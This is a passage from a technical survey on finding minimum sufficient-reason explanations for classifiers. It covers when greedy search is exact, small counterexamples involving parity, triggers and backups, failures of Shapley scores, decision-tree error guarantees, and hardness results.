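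However, El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) prove in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* that finding a minimum explanation is NP-complete for monotone networks with step activations, which jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Their proof encodes set cover as a network. Each input represents a set, and each hidden unit represents an element and switches on when some set containing that element is present. The output switches on when every element is covered.

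They then state that greedy search becomes exact under these assumptions:

- The network is fully connected, with no negative weights.
- The activation functions are continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and never decreasing, as with the common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.
- Every feature has a lower and an upper bound, and the classifier compares the output with a threshold.

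Their algorithm scores each feature once on its own, sorts the features, and adds them in that order without rescoring.

This theorem is false as stated. Consider the network

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.4·(x3 + x4 + x5),

with a threshold of 0.9 and all five binary inputs on. It meets every assumption. Keeping x1 and x2 gives an output of 1, so {x1, x2} is sufficient. But x1 and x2 each contribute nothing alone, while the other three contribute 0.4 each, so the algorithm returns {x3, x4, x5}. Rescoring after each step gives the same result. The algorithm for contrastive reasons fails on this network too. It switches off x1, x2 and one other feature, although x1 and x3 would do.

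The error is in a lemma that the effects of any two features on the output stay in the same proportion at every input. This is true of a single unit, but different hidden units can weight the features differently, and the proof treats the units' coefficients as equal. Where the lemma holds, the network applies one non-decreasing function to one weighted sum, so it is again a linear classifier. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) shows that in any ReLU network with non-negative weights, a feature's effect never shrinks as the other inputs rise. On binary inputs this means increasing returns, as with x1 and x2 in the example.

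Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimum sufficient reason for every monotone network. Let each input be a person, and add a unit ReLU(xi + xj − 1) for every two people who know each other. The output then counts the acquainted pairs among the people who are kept. With a threshold of k(k − 1)/2, a sufficient reason with k features exists only if some k people all know one another, and finding such a group is NP-hard. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) credits *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider) with the stronger result that the problem is W[2]-hard for monotone networks. This makes an efficient method unlikely even when the minimum explanation is small.

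*Minimal Explanations for Neural Network Predictions* (El Harzli et al., 2022) contains an earlier, broader version of the claim. It states that greedy search is exact for general networks under mild assumptions on the activations, when disregarded features take a fixed baseline value. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the corresponding problem for sufficient reasons is NP-complete. For a classifier with two classes, swapping the input and the baseline turns one problem into the other, so both statements can be true only if P = NP.

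The explanation sizes measured in the monotone paper are still informative as upper limits on the minimum size. On a loan dataset with 28 features, sufficient reasons contained 27.6 features on average and contrastive reasons contained 1.8. On a dataset of blog pages, changing one feature was always enough to change the prediction, so those explanations are minimum because none can be smaller.

### When the prediction need only hold with probability δ

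A strict sufficient reason can be large even for a linear model. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 binary features, all of them on. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. Every strict sufficient reason therefore needs at least 251 features, the first and 250 others. If the features outside the explanation are set by fair coin flips, about 500 of the 999 small ones are on, and the first feature alone preserves the prediction with a probability above 0.999999.

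In the five-weight example, fixing x1 alone keeps the answer at yes with probability 13/16, so x1 is a complete explanation for δ = 0.8. But the score is no longer modular. In units of 1/32, it is 15 for the empty set, 26 for x1, 20 each for x2 and x3, 32 for {x1, x2} and 24 for {x2, x3}. The interaction of x1 and x2 is therefore +1 and that of x2 and x3 is −1, so the score is neither submodular nor supermodular.

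Ranking by weight is still exact. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that if the features are binary and the free ones are independent fair coin flips, the k features that most help the prediction form the best set of size k. This again follows from an exchange argument. A free feature takes its worse value half the time, so leaving a small weight free is always better than leaving a large one free. Ranking is exact here because the order of the features never changes, and it doesn't require diminishing returns.

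The hard part is knowing when to stop. Computing the probability exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, and so is finding the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason. Sampling can estimate the probability but can't settle whether it lies just above or just below δ. The paper's algorithm therefore draws a new threshold δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, which makes it unlikely that a probability falls too close to the threshold, and then finds the smallest sufficient k by binary search. With high probability, the result is a minimum explanation for δ*.

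The explanation may be far larger than the minimum for δ. For any δ and any ε, there are linear models with d features where raising the threshold from δ to δ + ε multiplies the minimum size by nearly √d. A user can aim slightly above δ to guarantee reaching it, or slightly below δ to guarantee an explanation no larger than the minimum for δ, but the method doesn't guarantee both. It also takes a lot of computation. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01, the sample-size formula gives more than 100 million samples at each step of the search.

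Ranking features by weight depends on each feature being equally likely to be on or off. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 2, the threshold is 5, and both are on. If the first is on in 99 percent of cases and the second in 10 percent, keeping the heavier feature preserves the prediction 10 percent of the time, while keeping the lighter one preserves it 99 percent of the time. The paper leaves open whether an efficient method exists for independent features with unequal probabilities. It proves that, for linear models in that setting, an explanation from which no single feature can be removed is subset-minimal. Backward search therefore still guarantees a subset-minimal explanation for these models, though it does not for models in general.

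### Which models qualify, and why a surrogate does not

Nobody seems to have counted how many deployed models meet these conditions. Linear classifiers, naive Bayes and additive models meet the strict conditions by design if their features can vary independently. The probabilistic result needs a stronger assumption, that features behave like fair coin flips, and few real datasets satisfy it. Standard image classifiers and language models are neither linear nor additive.

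According to *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, practical applications often require monotonicity, but usually only for some features. Imposing it on all features can reduce accuracy. El Harzli and colleagues reached 60 percent on the loan data, where the best published result was 65.2 percent. Requiring non-negative weights is stricter than requiring monotonicity, and *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks trained to be monotone tend to mix positive and negative weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete.

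Fitting a linear model to a network near one input, as LIME does, and then explaining the linear model exactly gives a minimum explanation of the linear model, which may not be sufficient for the network. For the five-input network above, the linear model that fits best over all 32 inputs has weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and an intercept of −0.25. At the input being explained, it gives 1.95 and the network gives 2.2. The linear model's minimum explanations have three features, while the network's has two. One of the linear model's explanations, {x1, x3, x4}, is not sufficient for the network, whose output can fall to 0.8 when only those three features are fixed.

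Koriche and colleagues work out how much a good fit does guarantee. They compare the fidelity error, which is the average squared gap between the two models, with the relevance error, which for a classifier is how often its answer changes among inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to x. For a linear model with k nonzero weights that matches the network exactly at x, the relevance error is at most

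(1 + e^(−σ))^k

times the fidelity error, where a larger σ means that the sampled inputs lie closer to x. The factor arises because the inputs that agree with x on k features may be a small share of the sample, and all of the misfit could be concentrated there. With k = 5 and a fidelity error of 2 percent, the bound is 3.8 percent at σ = 2 but 64 percent at σ = 0, where the sample covers all inputs equally. LIME doesn't get even this guarantee, since its linear models generally fail to match the network at x. The bound also concerns only how well the chosen features explain the prediction, so a smaller set might do just as well.

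## Small examples in which feature interactions defeat greedy search

Greedy search is exact for linear classifiers because the features keep the same order of importance whatever else is in the set. If that order can change, greedy search can fail with only a handful of features. The examples below have ten or eleven features, few enough to check every score by hand.

### Parity

Suppose a model has ten features, each independently 0 or 1 with equal chance. It outputs x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, and ignores the other eight. Neither x1 nor x2 alone helps predict the output, so the sufficiency score is 1/2 for every set that lacks at least one of them and 1 for every set that contains both.

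All first-round gains are zero, so forward search picks its first feature by its tie-breaking rule. Once it has picked x1 or x2, adding the other gains 1/2 and the search ends. With random tie-breaking, it selects 4.7 features on average and all ten at worst, though two suffice. With 100 features, the average is 34.7. Backward search finds the pair directly, because deleting an unused feature leaves the score unchanged, while deleting x1 or x2 lowers it by 1/2.

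Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use parity to show that information gain is not submodular. They were choosing sensors that most reduce uncertainty about some quantity Z. If Z = X XOR Y, where X and Y are independent fair coin flips, Z carries one bit of uncertainty. Observing either input alone gains 0 bits of information about Z, while observing both gains 1 bit, so the submodularity ratio γ is 0.

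They also prove that information gain is submodular when the observations are independent given Z, as a naive Bayes classifier assumes. Parity violates this condition because X and Z together determine Y.

The condition guarantees submodularity for information gain but not for the quality of decisions. Krause and Guestrin's *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of observations for choosing an action is not submodular even in naive Bayes models, since it may take several observations to change the choice. For example, suppose Z is 1 with probability 0.8 and two sensors each report it correctly 75 percent of the time. With only one sensor, Z = 1 remains the better guess even if the sensor reports 0, so accuracy stays at 80 percent. With both sensors, Z = 0 becomes the better guess when both report 0, which raises accuracy to 86.25 percent.

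### A trigger among decoys

In the parity example, forward search had no information to guide it, but it can also have misleading information. Suppose nine weak features each add 0.1 to the score, while features a and b add 1.0 if both are present and nothing otherwise. If the target is 0.9, forward search selects all nine weak features, although a and b alone would be enough. A planted backdoor that needs two phrases at once would have roughly this form.

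At the first step, adding a weak feature gains 0.1, while adding a or b alone gains 0, so forward search takes a weak feature. The gains of the remaining features don't change, so it continues until it has all nine weak features and a score of 0.9. The set {a, b} scores 1.0 with two features. If we replace the nine weak features with 100 that are worth 0.009 each, forward search returns all 100, so no fixed factor bounds how much larger its set can be than the smallest one. γ is again 0.

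Backward search starts at 1.9. Deleting a weak feature leaves 1.8, while deleting a or b leaves 0.9, so the search deletes all nine weak features and stops at {a, b}.

### A cause with a backup

The reverse failure needs a feature that looks dispensable because others can replace it. Let the score be 1 if c is present or all of d1 to d9 are, and 0 otherwise, plus 0.01 for each d present. The target score is 1.

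The full set scores 1.09. Deleting c leaves the score at 1.09, because the nine d's together make up for its loss, while deleting any d lowers it to 1.08. Backward search therefore deletes c. Deleting any d would now drop the score to 0.08, so the search stops with nine features even though c alone suffices. Forward search picks c in its first step and stops. It succeeds even though γ is only about 0.02, so a low γ removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the search fails.

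Backward search can fail even when the score has diminishing returns. Suppose c still contributes 1 alone and each d contributes 1/9, with the combined total capped at 1, and each d still adds its extra 0.01 outside the cap. This score is submodular, so Wolsey's bound applies to forward search, but backward search still deletes c first and ends with the nine d's.

Joint effects can cause forward search to fail, and backups can cause backward search to fail. If the score is monotone, backward search always ends at a subset-minimal explanation, so it can miss the minimum only if another subset-minimal explanation exists. Even when there is a backup, backward search can succeed. In the trigger example, the nine weak features are a backup for {a, b}, but the search still finds the pair.

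Running both searches and keeping the smaller result handles all three examples, but it fails after a small change to the trigger example: a bonus of 1.0 when all nine weak features are present. The gains in forward search are the same as before, so it returns the nine. Backward search now starts at 2.9, where deleting a leaves 1.9 and deleting a weak feature leaves 1.8. It deletes a, then b, and also returns the nine.

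| Score | Minimum | Forward search | Backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two, ten features | 2 | 2 to 10 | 2 |
| Trigger with nine decoys | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Cause with a backup | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Trigger with a bonus for all nine decoys | 2 | 9 | 9 |

### Backward search on trained models

Two methods from 2018 applied backward search to neural networks. One was input reduction, which Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) described in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. It repeatedly deletes the word whose removal least lowers the model's confidence, and stops before the prediction changes. They used gradients to estimate the effect of every deletion at once, and tested the method on questions about a text (SQuAD), questions about an image (VQA), and pairs of sentences in which the model judges whether the first implies the second (SNLI).

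One of their examples shows how deleting one word can change the importance of another. The question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the search deleted "contest", the most important word was "advertisement". After it also deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important word, so the search deleted it next. The model's answer stayed the same throughout. A ranking computed just after "contest" was deleted would therefore have put a word the model didn't need at the top.

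The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. These lengths are close to the minimum regardless of feature interactions, because an explanation needs at least one word unless the model gives the same answer to an empty input. When people saw the reduced inputs instead of the full ones, their scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA. On SNLI, their accuracy fell from 76.4 to 27.7 percent for implied sentences, but only from 55.4 to 52.7 percent for neutral ones.

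Feng and colleagues attribute such short reduced inputs to the models' overconfidence on unnatural inputs. They tested this by training the models further to be uncertain on reduced inputs. The average reduced question on SQuAD grew to 4.97 words, while accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same (77.4 before, 78.0 after). The minimum explanation therefore depends partly on how a model treats inputs unlike any it was trained on.

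Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, looked for sufficient input subsets, small sets of features that keep the model's confidence above a threshold when average values replace everything else. They chose backward search because it scores features in the presence of the others, and they consider submodularity an inappropriate assumption for learned functions. Their method differs from plain backward search in two ways:

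- It deletes features until none are left, then restores them in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. Stopping at the first drop below the threshold could miss smaller sets, because the score may recover later.
- It masks the set it has found and searches the remaining features for another, until what remains is no longer sufficient.

The first change guarantees that no single feature can be removed from the result, but this ensures a subset-minimal result only if the score is monotone. The second change partly solves the problem of backups. In the example with c, the method first returns the nine d's, masks them, and then finds {c}. In the example that defeated both searches, it finds {a, b} on its second pass. The method fails when the large and small explanations overlap. If a further feature e is needed alongside either c or the nine d's, the first pass returns e and the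 d's. Once these are masked, c alone is insufficient, so the method reports ten features even though {c, e} would be enough.

On beer reviews, Carter and colleagues compared the sets they found by backward search with sets of the same size chosen by three attribution methods, including LIME. The attribution methods' sets often failed to reach the threshold, and they became significantly larger when features were added until they did. So backward search beat one-pass rankings on these models, but the comparison does not establish how far the backward-search sets were from the minimum.

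A follow-up paper, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), applied the method to image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, less than 5 percent of an image's pixels was enough, on average, for 99 percent confidence. That is about 50 of 1,024 pixels, and they looked meaningless to people. The subsets were specific to the trained network they came from. One network classified its own 5 percent subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second network with the same architecture reached only 25.8 percent on them.

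For one architecture, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom border, which Carter and colleagues traced to how backward search broke ties. A user could easily have mistaken the border for a feature the network had learned to use.

Backward search is slow for large inputs. Ranking 1,024 pixels takes about 525,000 model runs, and ranking those in a 299-by-299 image would take about 4 billion. The follow-up paper therefore orders pixels by gradient and masks many at a time, which needs one gradient computation per batch. The resulting sets are still sufficient but may be larger.

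### Shapley scores that rank irrelevant features first

Shapley values reflect joint effects because they cover every order of adding features, but they can still rank features poorly. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree with four binary features that outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. Fixing x2, x3 and x4 guarantees that output, and these three features form the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no such reason, so x1 is irrelevant here.

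When the score is the average output, x1 has a Shapley value of 0.172 and the other three features have −0.120 each. Although x1 is irrelevant, it has the largest absolute value, so keeping features in decreasing order of absolute value until the prediction is certain requires all four instead of three.

However, the output is 0, so a positive value counts against the prediction. If we score sets by the probability of keeping the prediction, all four signs flip, x1 comes last, and the top three features are the minimum explanation. Both greedy searches also find it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this argument about signs because x1 plays no part in fixing or changing this prediction. A defender of Shapley values could reply that x1 = 0 makes an output of 1 more likely on average, which is what the score measures.

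They also counted such cases over all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7 percent of the functions, at least one input has an irrelevant feature with a larger absolute value than a relevant one. The rate per input is much lower, with 105,184 cases among about 1.05 million inputs, or at most 10 percent. Requiring the two features' values to have the same sign leaves 11.7 percent of functions and about 1 percent of inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

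The problem also occurs in trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, trained decision trees on six datasets with six to ten binary features and computed exact Shapley values for every possible input. An irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for 3.1 percent of inputs on one dataset, between 25 and 33 percent on two, and between 56 and 60 percent on the other three. On the dataset xd6, at least two of the top three features were irrelevant for 25.8 percent of inputs. SHAP, a popular tool that estimates Shapley values, ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5 percent of the 3,200 inputs.

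A relevant feature can even score zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model that outputs 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs 3/2 when x2 = 1 and −1/2 when x2 = 0. At the input (1, 1), fixing x1 determines the output. The average outputs are 3/4 with no features fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 5/4 with x2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Adding x1 first raises the average by 1/4 and adding it second lowers it by 1/4, so its Shapley value is 0, while that of x2 is 1/4. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), by the same group, had already shown that this also happens in continuous models whose output changes at a limited rate.

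*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes these failures entirely to the value function. In the last example, a set gets a high score for raising the output, but an explanation should keep the output unchanged. If we instead score a set by the probability that the output stays at 1, x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. That change alone does not help with the four-feature tree, where it flips the signs but leaves the absolute values unchanged. The group's replacement value function scores a set 1 if it is a strict sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, which guarantees that irrelevant features get a Shapley value of zero.

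Forward greedy search could not use this replacement, because adding a feature gains nothing unless it completes a sufficient reason. Ranking features by the replacement's Shapley values does not guarantee a minimum explanation either. If the sufficient pairs are {a, b} and {c, d}, all four features tie at 1/4, so the top two could be a and c, which are not sufficient together.

### Scoring more than one feature at a time

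Hsieh and colleagues use regression to estimate the average contributions that guide their variant of greedy search. At each step they score 5,000 random groups of unchosen features together with the current set, fit a linear regression to those scores, and add the 5 percent of features with the largest coefficients.

Their comparison with simpler versions shows that both the regression and the repetition helped. The table gives their robustness score, where higher is better.

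| Method | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, repeated at each step | 98.0 | 31.6 |
| Regression, once | 86.4 | 24.5 |
| Plain forward search | 83.6 | 21.2 |
| Ranking by gradient | 88.0 | 27.1 |

Plain forward search did worse than ranking pixels by gradient. Joint effects may not be the only reason, because the forward search too added 5 percent of the pixels at a time (about 39 on MNIST) without rescoring within a batch.

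In the trigger example, a has an average gain of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the decoys, because b is present in half of the random groups. This gain halves with each added part, to 0.25 for three parts, 0.125 for four and 0.0625 for five. At five parts the decoys again have the higher average gain, and the search returns nine features where five suffice. Sampling also limits the size of the interactions the regression can detect. A group of twelve features appears complete in only about one of 5,000 random groups, so the regression can't reliably detect its effect even without decoys.

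Pair lookahead scores every single feature and every pair by gain per feature. It finds {a, b} at once, but no pair gains anything when the trigger has three parts. Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation, since 50 features form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 groups of four. Grouping features in advance, for example into sentences instead of words, requires less computation. However, it reveals a trigger only if all the parts fall into one group, and the explanation then includes everything else in that group.

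Greedy search can also be run from every possible set of d features, a variant that Nemhauser and Wolsey studied. Krause and Guestrin use a version of it for observations with unequal costs. Their guarantee assumes a submodular score and uses d = 3, which requires on the order of n^5 score computations. For triggers, the method works whenever a starting set contains all parts but one, because adding the last part then produces the full gain. It fails when the trigger has d + 2 parts.

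Beam search keeps several partial sets at each step instead of one. In the trigger example, nine decoys score higher than a and b in the first round, so the beam must hold ten sets to keep one of them. With 100 decoys, it must hold 101. For a three-part trigger among nine decoys, 63 of the 66 possible pairs rank ahead of the first useful pair.

The next table compares these methods on triggers among decoys worth 0.1 each. It gives the compute per step or per full search, as a multiple of plain forward search with 50 features.

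| Method | Approximate cost | Parts at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forward search | 1 | 2 |
| Beam of ten sets, nine decoys | 10 | 3 |
| Pair lookahead | 25 | 3 |
| Start from every feature | 50 | 3 |
| Regression on 5,000 groups | 100 | 5 |
| Start from every pair | 1,225 | 4 |

A beam helps backward search with less computation. In the example with c, a beam of two is enough, because the second set it keeps still contains c. Feng and colleagues used a beam of five for input reduction and found that larger beams gave comparable results. A beam of five fails if the small explanation consists of four features that are all necessary, with the nine d's as backup. The search can then delete two of the four in six ways without changing the model's output, and the resulting sets fill the beam before any set that keeps all four.

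## Decision trees, where the error is irregular but the count of mistakes is not

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Trees are convenient for studying explanations because v(S) can be computed exactly, without sampling. No two leaves cover the same input, and the number of inputs at each leaf can be found by multiplication, so v(S) follows from adding up leaves. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example with three features. When only the third is fixed, 16 inputs are possible, and the leaves that agree with the prediction cover 3, 3 and 9 of them. Fixing that one feature therefore preserves the prediction with probability 15/16, but guaranteeing it requires fixing two features.

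### Counting mistakes

Bounia and Koriche (2023), in *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization*, study binary features with all combinations equally likely. They call an input a mistake if the tree labels it differently from x, and they define two quantities for a set S:

- µ(S) is the number of mistakes among the inputs that agree with x on S.
- ε(S), the error, is the share of those inputs that are mistakes. It equals 1 minus the sufficiency score.

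With d features, fixing S leaves 2^(d − |S|) inputs, so ε(S) = µ(S) / 2^(d − |S|).

Their example has three features. The classifier outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 0 or if all three features are 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1).

| Features kept | Inputs left | Mistakes µ | Error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| x1 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| x3 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
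| all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The error is not monotone. Fixing x1 raises it from 5/8 to 3/4, because this excludes the inputs where x1 and x2 are both 0. All six of the error's interactions are negative in this example, so it is submodular, although Bounia and Koriche also take the example to show that the error is neither submodular nor supermodular. But the function x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1) supports their general claim, because its interactions have mixed signs.

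The mistake count behaves much better. It never rises when a feature is added, since fixing a feature only removes inputs, and it is always supermodular. To see why, take two features i and j outside S:

1. µ(S) − µ(S + i) counts the mistakes that agree with x on S and differ from it on i.
2. µ(S + j) − µ(S + i + j) counts those of them that agree with x on j.
3. The difference between these numbers is the interaction of i and j. It counts the mistakes that differ from x on both features, and a count can't be negative.

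The proof works for any classifier with binary features, not just trees. All the candidates in one round of greedy search have the same size, so the candidate with the fewest mistakes also has the lowest error. Ordinary greedy search on the error therefore makes the same choices as greedy search on µ, and the guarantees for µ apply to it. This equivalence fails if some feature values are more common than others, because two sets of equal size may then leave different shares of the inputs.

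### Two guarantees on the error

Bounia and Koriche start from a sufficient reason I and look for its lowest-error subset with at most k features. Greedy descent searches backward from I to the empty set and returns the best set it passed with at most k features. Greedy ascent searches forward within I and may use more than k features.

Both guarantees depend on the curvature c of µ, which compares the number of mistakes a feature removes when added last with the number it removes when added first. In the example, every feature removes one mistake when added last, while x1 and x2 each remove two when added first and x3 removes three. The lowest ratio is 1/3, so c = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

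Descent returns a set whose error is at most (e^p − 1)/p times the best possible, where p = c/(1 − c). Here p = 2, so the factor is about 3.2. The paper states that p is below 1, but that is true only when c is below 1/2. Starting from a subset-minimal set I ensures only that c is below 1, which makes p finite.

For ascent, the paper states a factor of 1/(1 − c), which is 3 here, but the proof establishes it for the number of mistakes, not for the error. Each extra feature halves the number of inputs left, so the same number of mistakes gives twice the error. If ascent uses two more features than the best set, the factor for the error is 12 instead of 3. The paper also limits ascent to k⌈ln(2e/c)⌉ features, but the proof equates 1/c with a difference between mistake counts, and in the example 1/c is 1.5 while the difference is 3.

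With k = 1, the best choice in the example is x3, with an error of 1/2. A factor of 3.2 allows an error of 1.6, so the guarantee is vacuous. Descent does well, though its result depends on how it breaks a tie in the first round. It ends at {x3} if it deletes x1 or x2 first, and at the empty set, with an error of 5/8, if it deletes x3 first.

The guarantees get worse quickly as I grows. Suppose I has n features and is a strict sufficient reason. Every mistake then differs from x on at least one feature of I, so some feature removes at least µ(∅)/n mistakes when added first. When added last, the same feature removes at most 2^(d − n), because only that many inputs differ from x on that feature and agree on the rest of I. It follows that

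1/(1 − c) ≥ ε(∅) · 2^n / n.

The table shows the result for a tree that gives the other answer on half of all inputs.

| Features in I | Descent factor, at least | Ascent factor (for mistakes), at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 422 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 51 |

A typical use of the method is to reduce an explanation from ten features to five. In that case, the descent guarantee is uninformative unless the best error is practically zero.

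Like the earlier guarantees on the score, even a good factor would limit only the error at a given size, not the size itself.

### Comparison with an exact solver

The searches do far better in experiments than these guarantees suggest. Bounia and Koriche trained decision trees on 50 public datasets and reported results for 25 of them, averaged over up to 150 test inputs per dataset. For I they used the features that the tree tests on the way to its answer, between 5 and 23 on average. The baseline encodes the problem as logical formulas and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the baseline finishes within 30 minutes, it finds the lowest error to within 0.001.

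The solver finished on ten datasets, where the average error was within 0.01 of the optimum for greedy descent and within 0.02 for greedy ascent. On seven others it sometimes ran out of time, and its answers were then worse than the greedy ones. On a dataset about contraceptive choice, for example, the solver's average error was 0.39, compared with 0.06 for both greedy searches. It never completed a search on the remaining eight. Greedy search always took less than 0.1 seconds.

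The experiments don't test the theorems, because the features on a tree's path can include redundant ones, in which case c can equal 1 and no guarantee applies. The paper gives the size limit as seven, but on eight datasets the average path has fewer than seven features, so keeping the whole path would give an error of zero. The reported errors on those datasets range from 0.08 to 0.37, so the experiments must have used a smaller limit.

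There is no evidence of how close greedy search came to the optimum on the eight largest datasets, where its errors were between 0.13 and 0.38. For a tree that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, fixing seven pixels and filling in the rest at random gave the wrong answer more than a third of the time. The optimum could have been found by exhaustive search, since a path of 23 features has only 245,157 subsets of size seven.

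*Enhancing the Intelligibility of Boolean Decision Trees* (Bounia, 2024) uses greedy search where the solver runs out of memory. On 18 smaller datasets, the paper compares greedy forward search with the solver, using size limits between three and seven. When the search started from the features on the path, the average difference was at most 0.006 on 16 datasets. It was 0.08 and 0.12 on the other two, which record employee attrition and fetal health. The paper reports absolute differences, so greedy search may have done better on these two. The solver averaged around 20 minutes on both, and in the 2023 experiments its timeouts had left it with much higher errors than greedy search on the same data.

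### Deleting features until none can go

Many users instead choose a target probability δ and want the smallest set of features that reaches it. The simplest approach is to go through the features in a fixed order, deleting each one if the rest still reach δ. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) call the result locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be removed without the probability falling below δ.

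For δ below 1, such a set need not be subset-minimal, because the error is not monotone. In the three-feature example with δ = 3/8, the set {x1, x2} keeps the prediction with probability 1/2. Removing either feature lowers this to 1/4, so deletion stops, although the empty set has probability 3/8 and therefore suffices. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a tree where deletion can't remove any of three features at δ = 5/8, although the empty set again suffices.

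Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva report that in earlier experiments on decision trees, 99.8 percent of the explanations found by deletion were provably subset-minimal, and that the explanations were often not much larger than the minimum.

In a tree from the same paper, with δ = 0.7, the size of the explanation depends on the order of deletion. Feature 3 alone reaches the target, but trying deletions in the order 3, 2, 1 removes feature 3 first and ends with {1, 2}, which is subset-minimal but twice the size. Backward greedy search compares all three deletions first. It removes feature 2, which leaves the highest probability, 0.8, and then removes feature 1, which leaves {3}.

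In Bounia's 2024 measurements across the 18 datasets, the average subset-minimal strict reason was between 7 and 60 percent larger than the average minimum one. The gap was largest on the fetal health data, where subset-minimal reasons averaged 17.3 features and minimum reasons averaged 10.8.

### Hardness results and their assumptions

Arenas and colleagues prove that, for every fixed δ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm finds minimum δ-sufficient reasons for all decision trees unless P = NP. If δ is part of the input, the same is true of finding even a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason. Both problems become tractable if every subtree shares only a bounded number of features with the rest of the tree, and finding a subset-minimal reason is also tractable if the tree is monotone. Bounia and Koriche show that choosing the best k features is NP-hard even within a given subset-minimal sufficient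 reason.

These results concern exact answers and leave open whether a fast method could get close. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that in general it could not. For any small constant τ, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart trees with n features of these two kinds:

- some set of at most n^τ features keeps the prediction with probability at least 1 − τ;
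- no set of fewer than n − n^τ features keeps it with probability even τ.

With a million features and τ = 0.1, these sizes are about 4 and 999,996, though the theorem covers only growth with n, not any particular n.

The construction resembles the earlier example of a cause with a backup. It starts from a tree T for which it is hard to tell whether fixing some set of features at 1 makes the output almost always 1. It then adds many new features and outputs 1 if T does or if all the new features are 1. If T has such a set, that set is a small explanation. Otherwise, any explanation must fix nearly all the new features.

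The theorem also explains why the guarantees on the error depend on curvature. For small enough τ, an algorithm that always came within a constant factor of the lowest error at a given size could distinguish the two kinds of tree, so no fast algorithm can have such a guarantee for all trees.

Kozachinskiy assumes that SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose running time is 2 raised to a power of log n. This is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Wäldchen and colleagues had earlier proved the same gap for Boolean circuits assuming only P ≠ NP. Both assumptions remain open.

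None of these theorems depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. That is below 2^(cn) for large n but still far above quasi-polynomial, so Kozachinskiy's assumption is unaffected.

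Hardness results that do rest on the hypothesis have lost their support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true. There is also an indirect effect on what follows from the W[2]-hardness of finding minimum explanations for monotone networks. That result makes fast methods unlikely only if certain problems stay hard when the solution is small. The hypothesis implied that they do, but that is now a separate assumption, which the new algorithm doesn't refute.

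The refutation makes no difference to the solvers in the experiments. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

### Strict reasons as a covering problem

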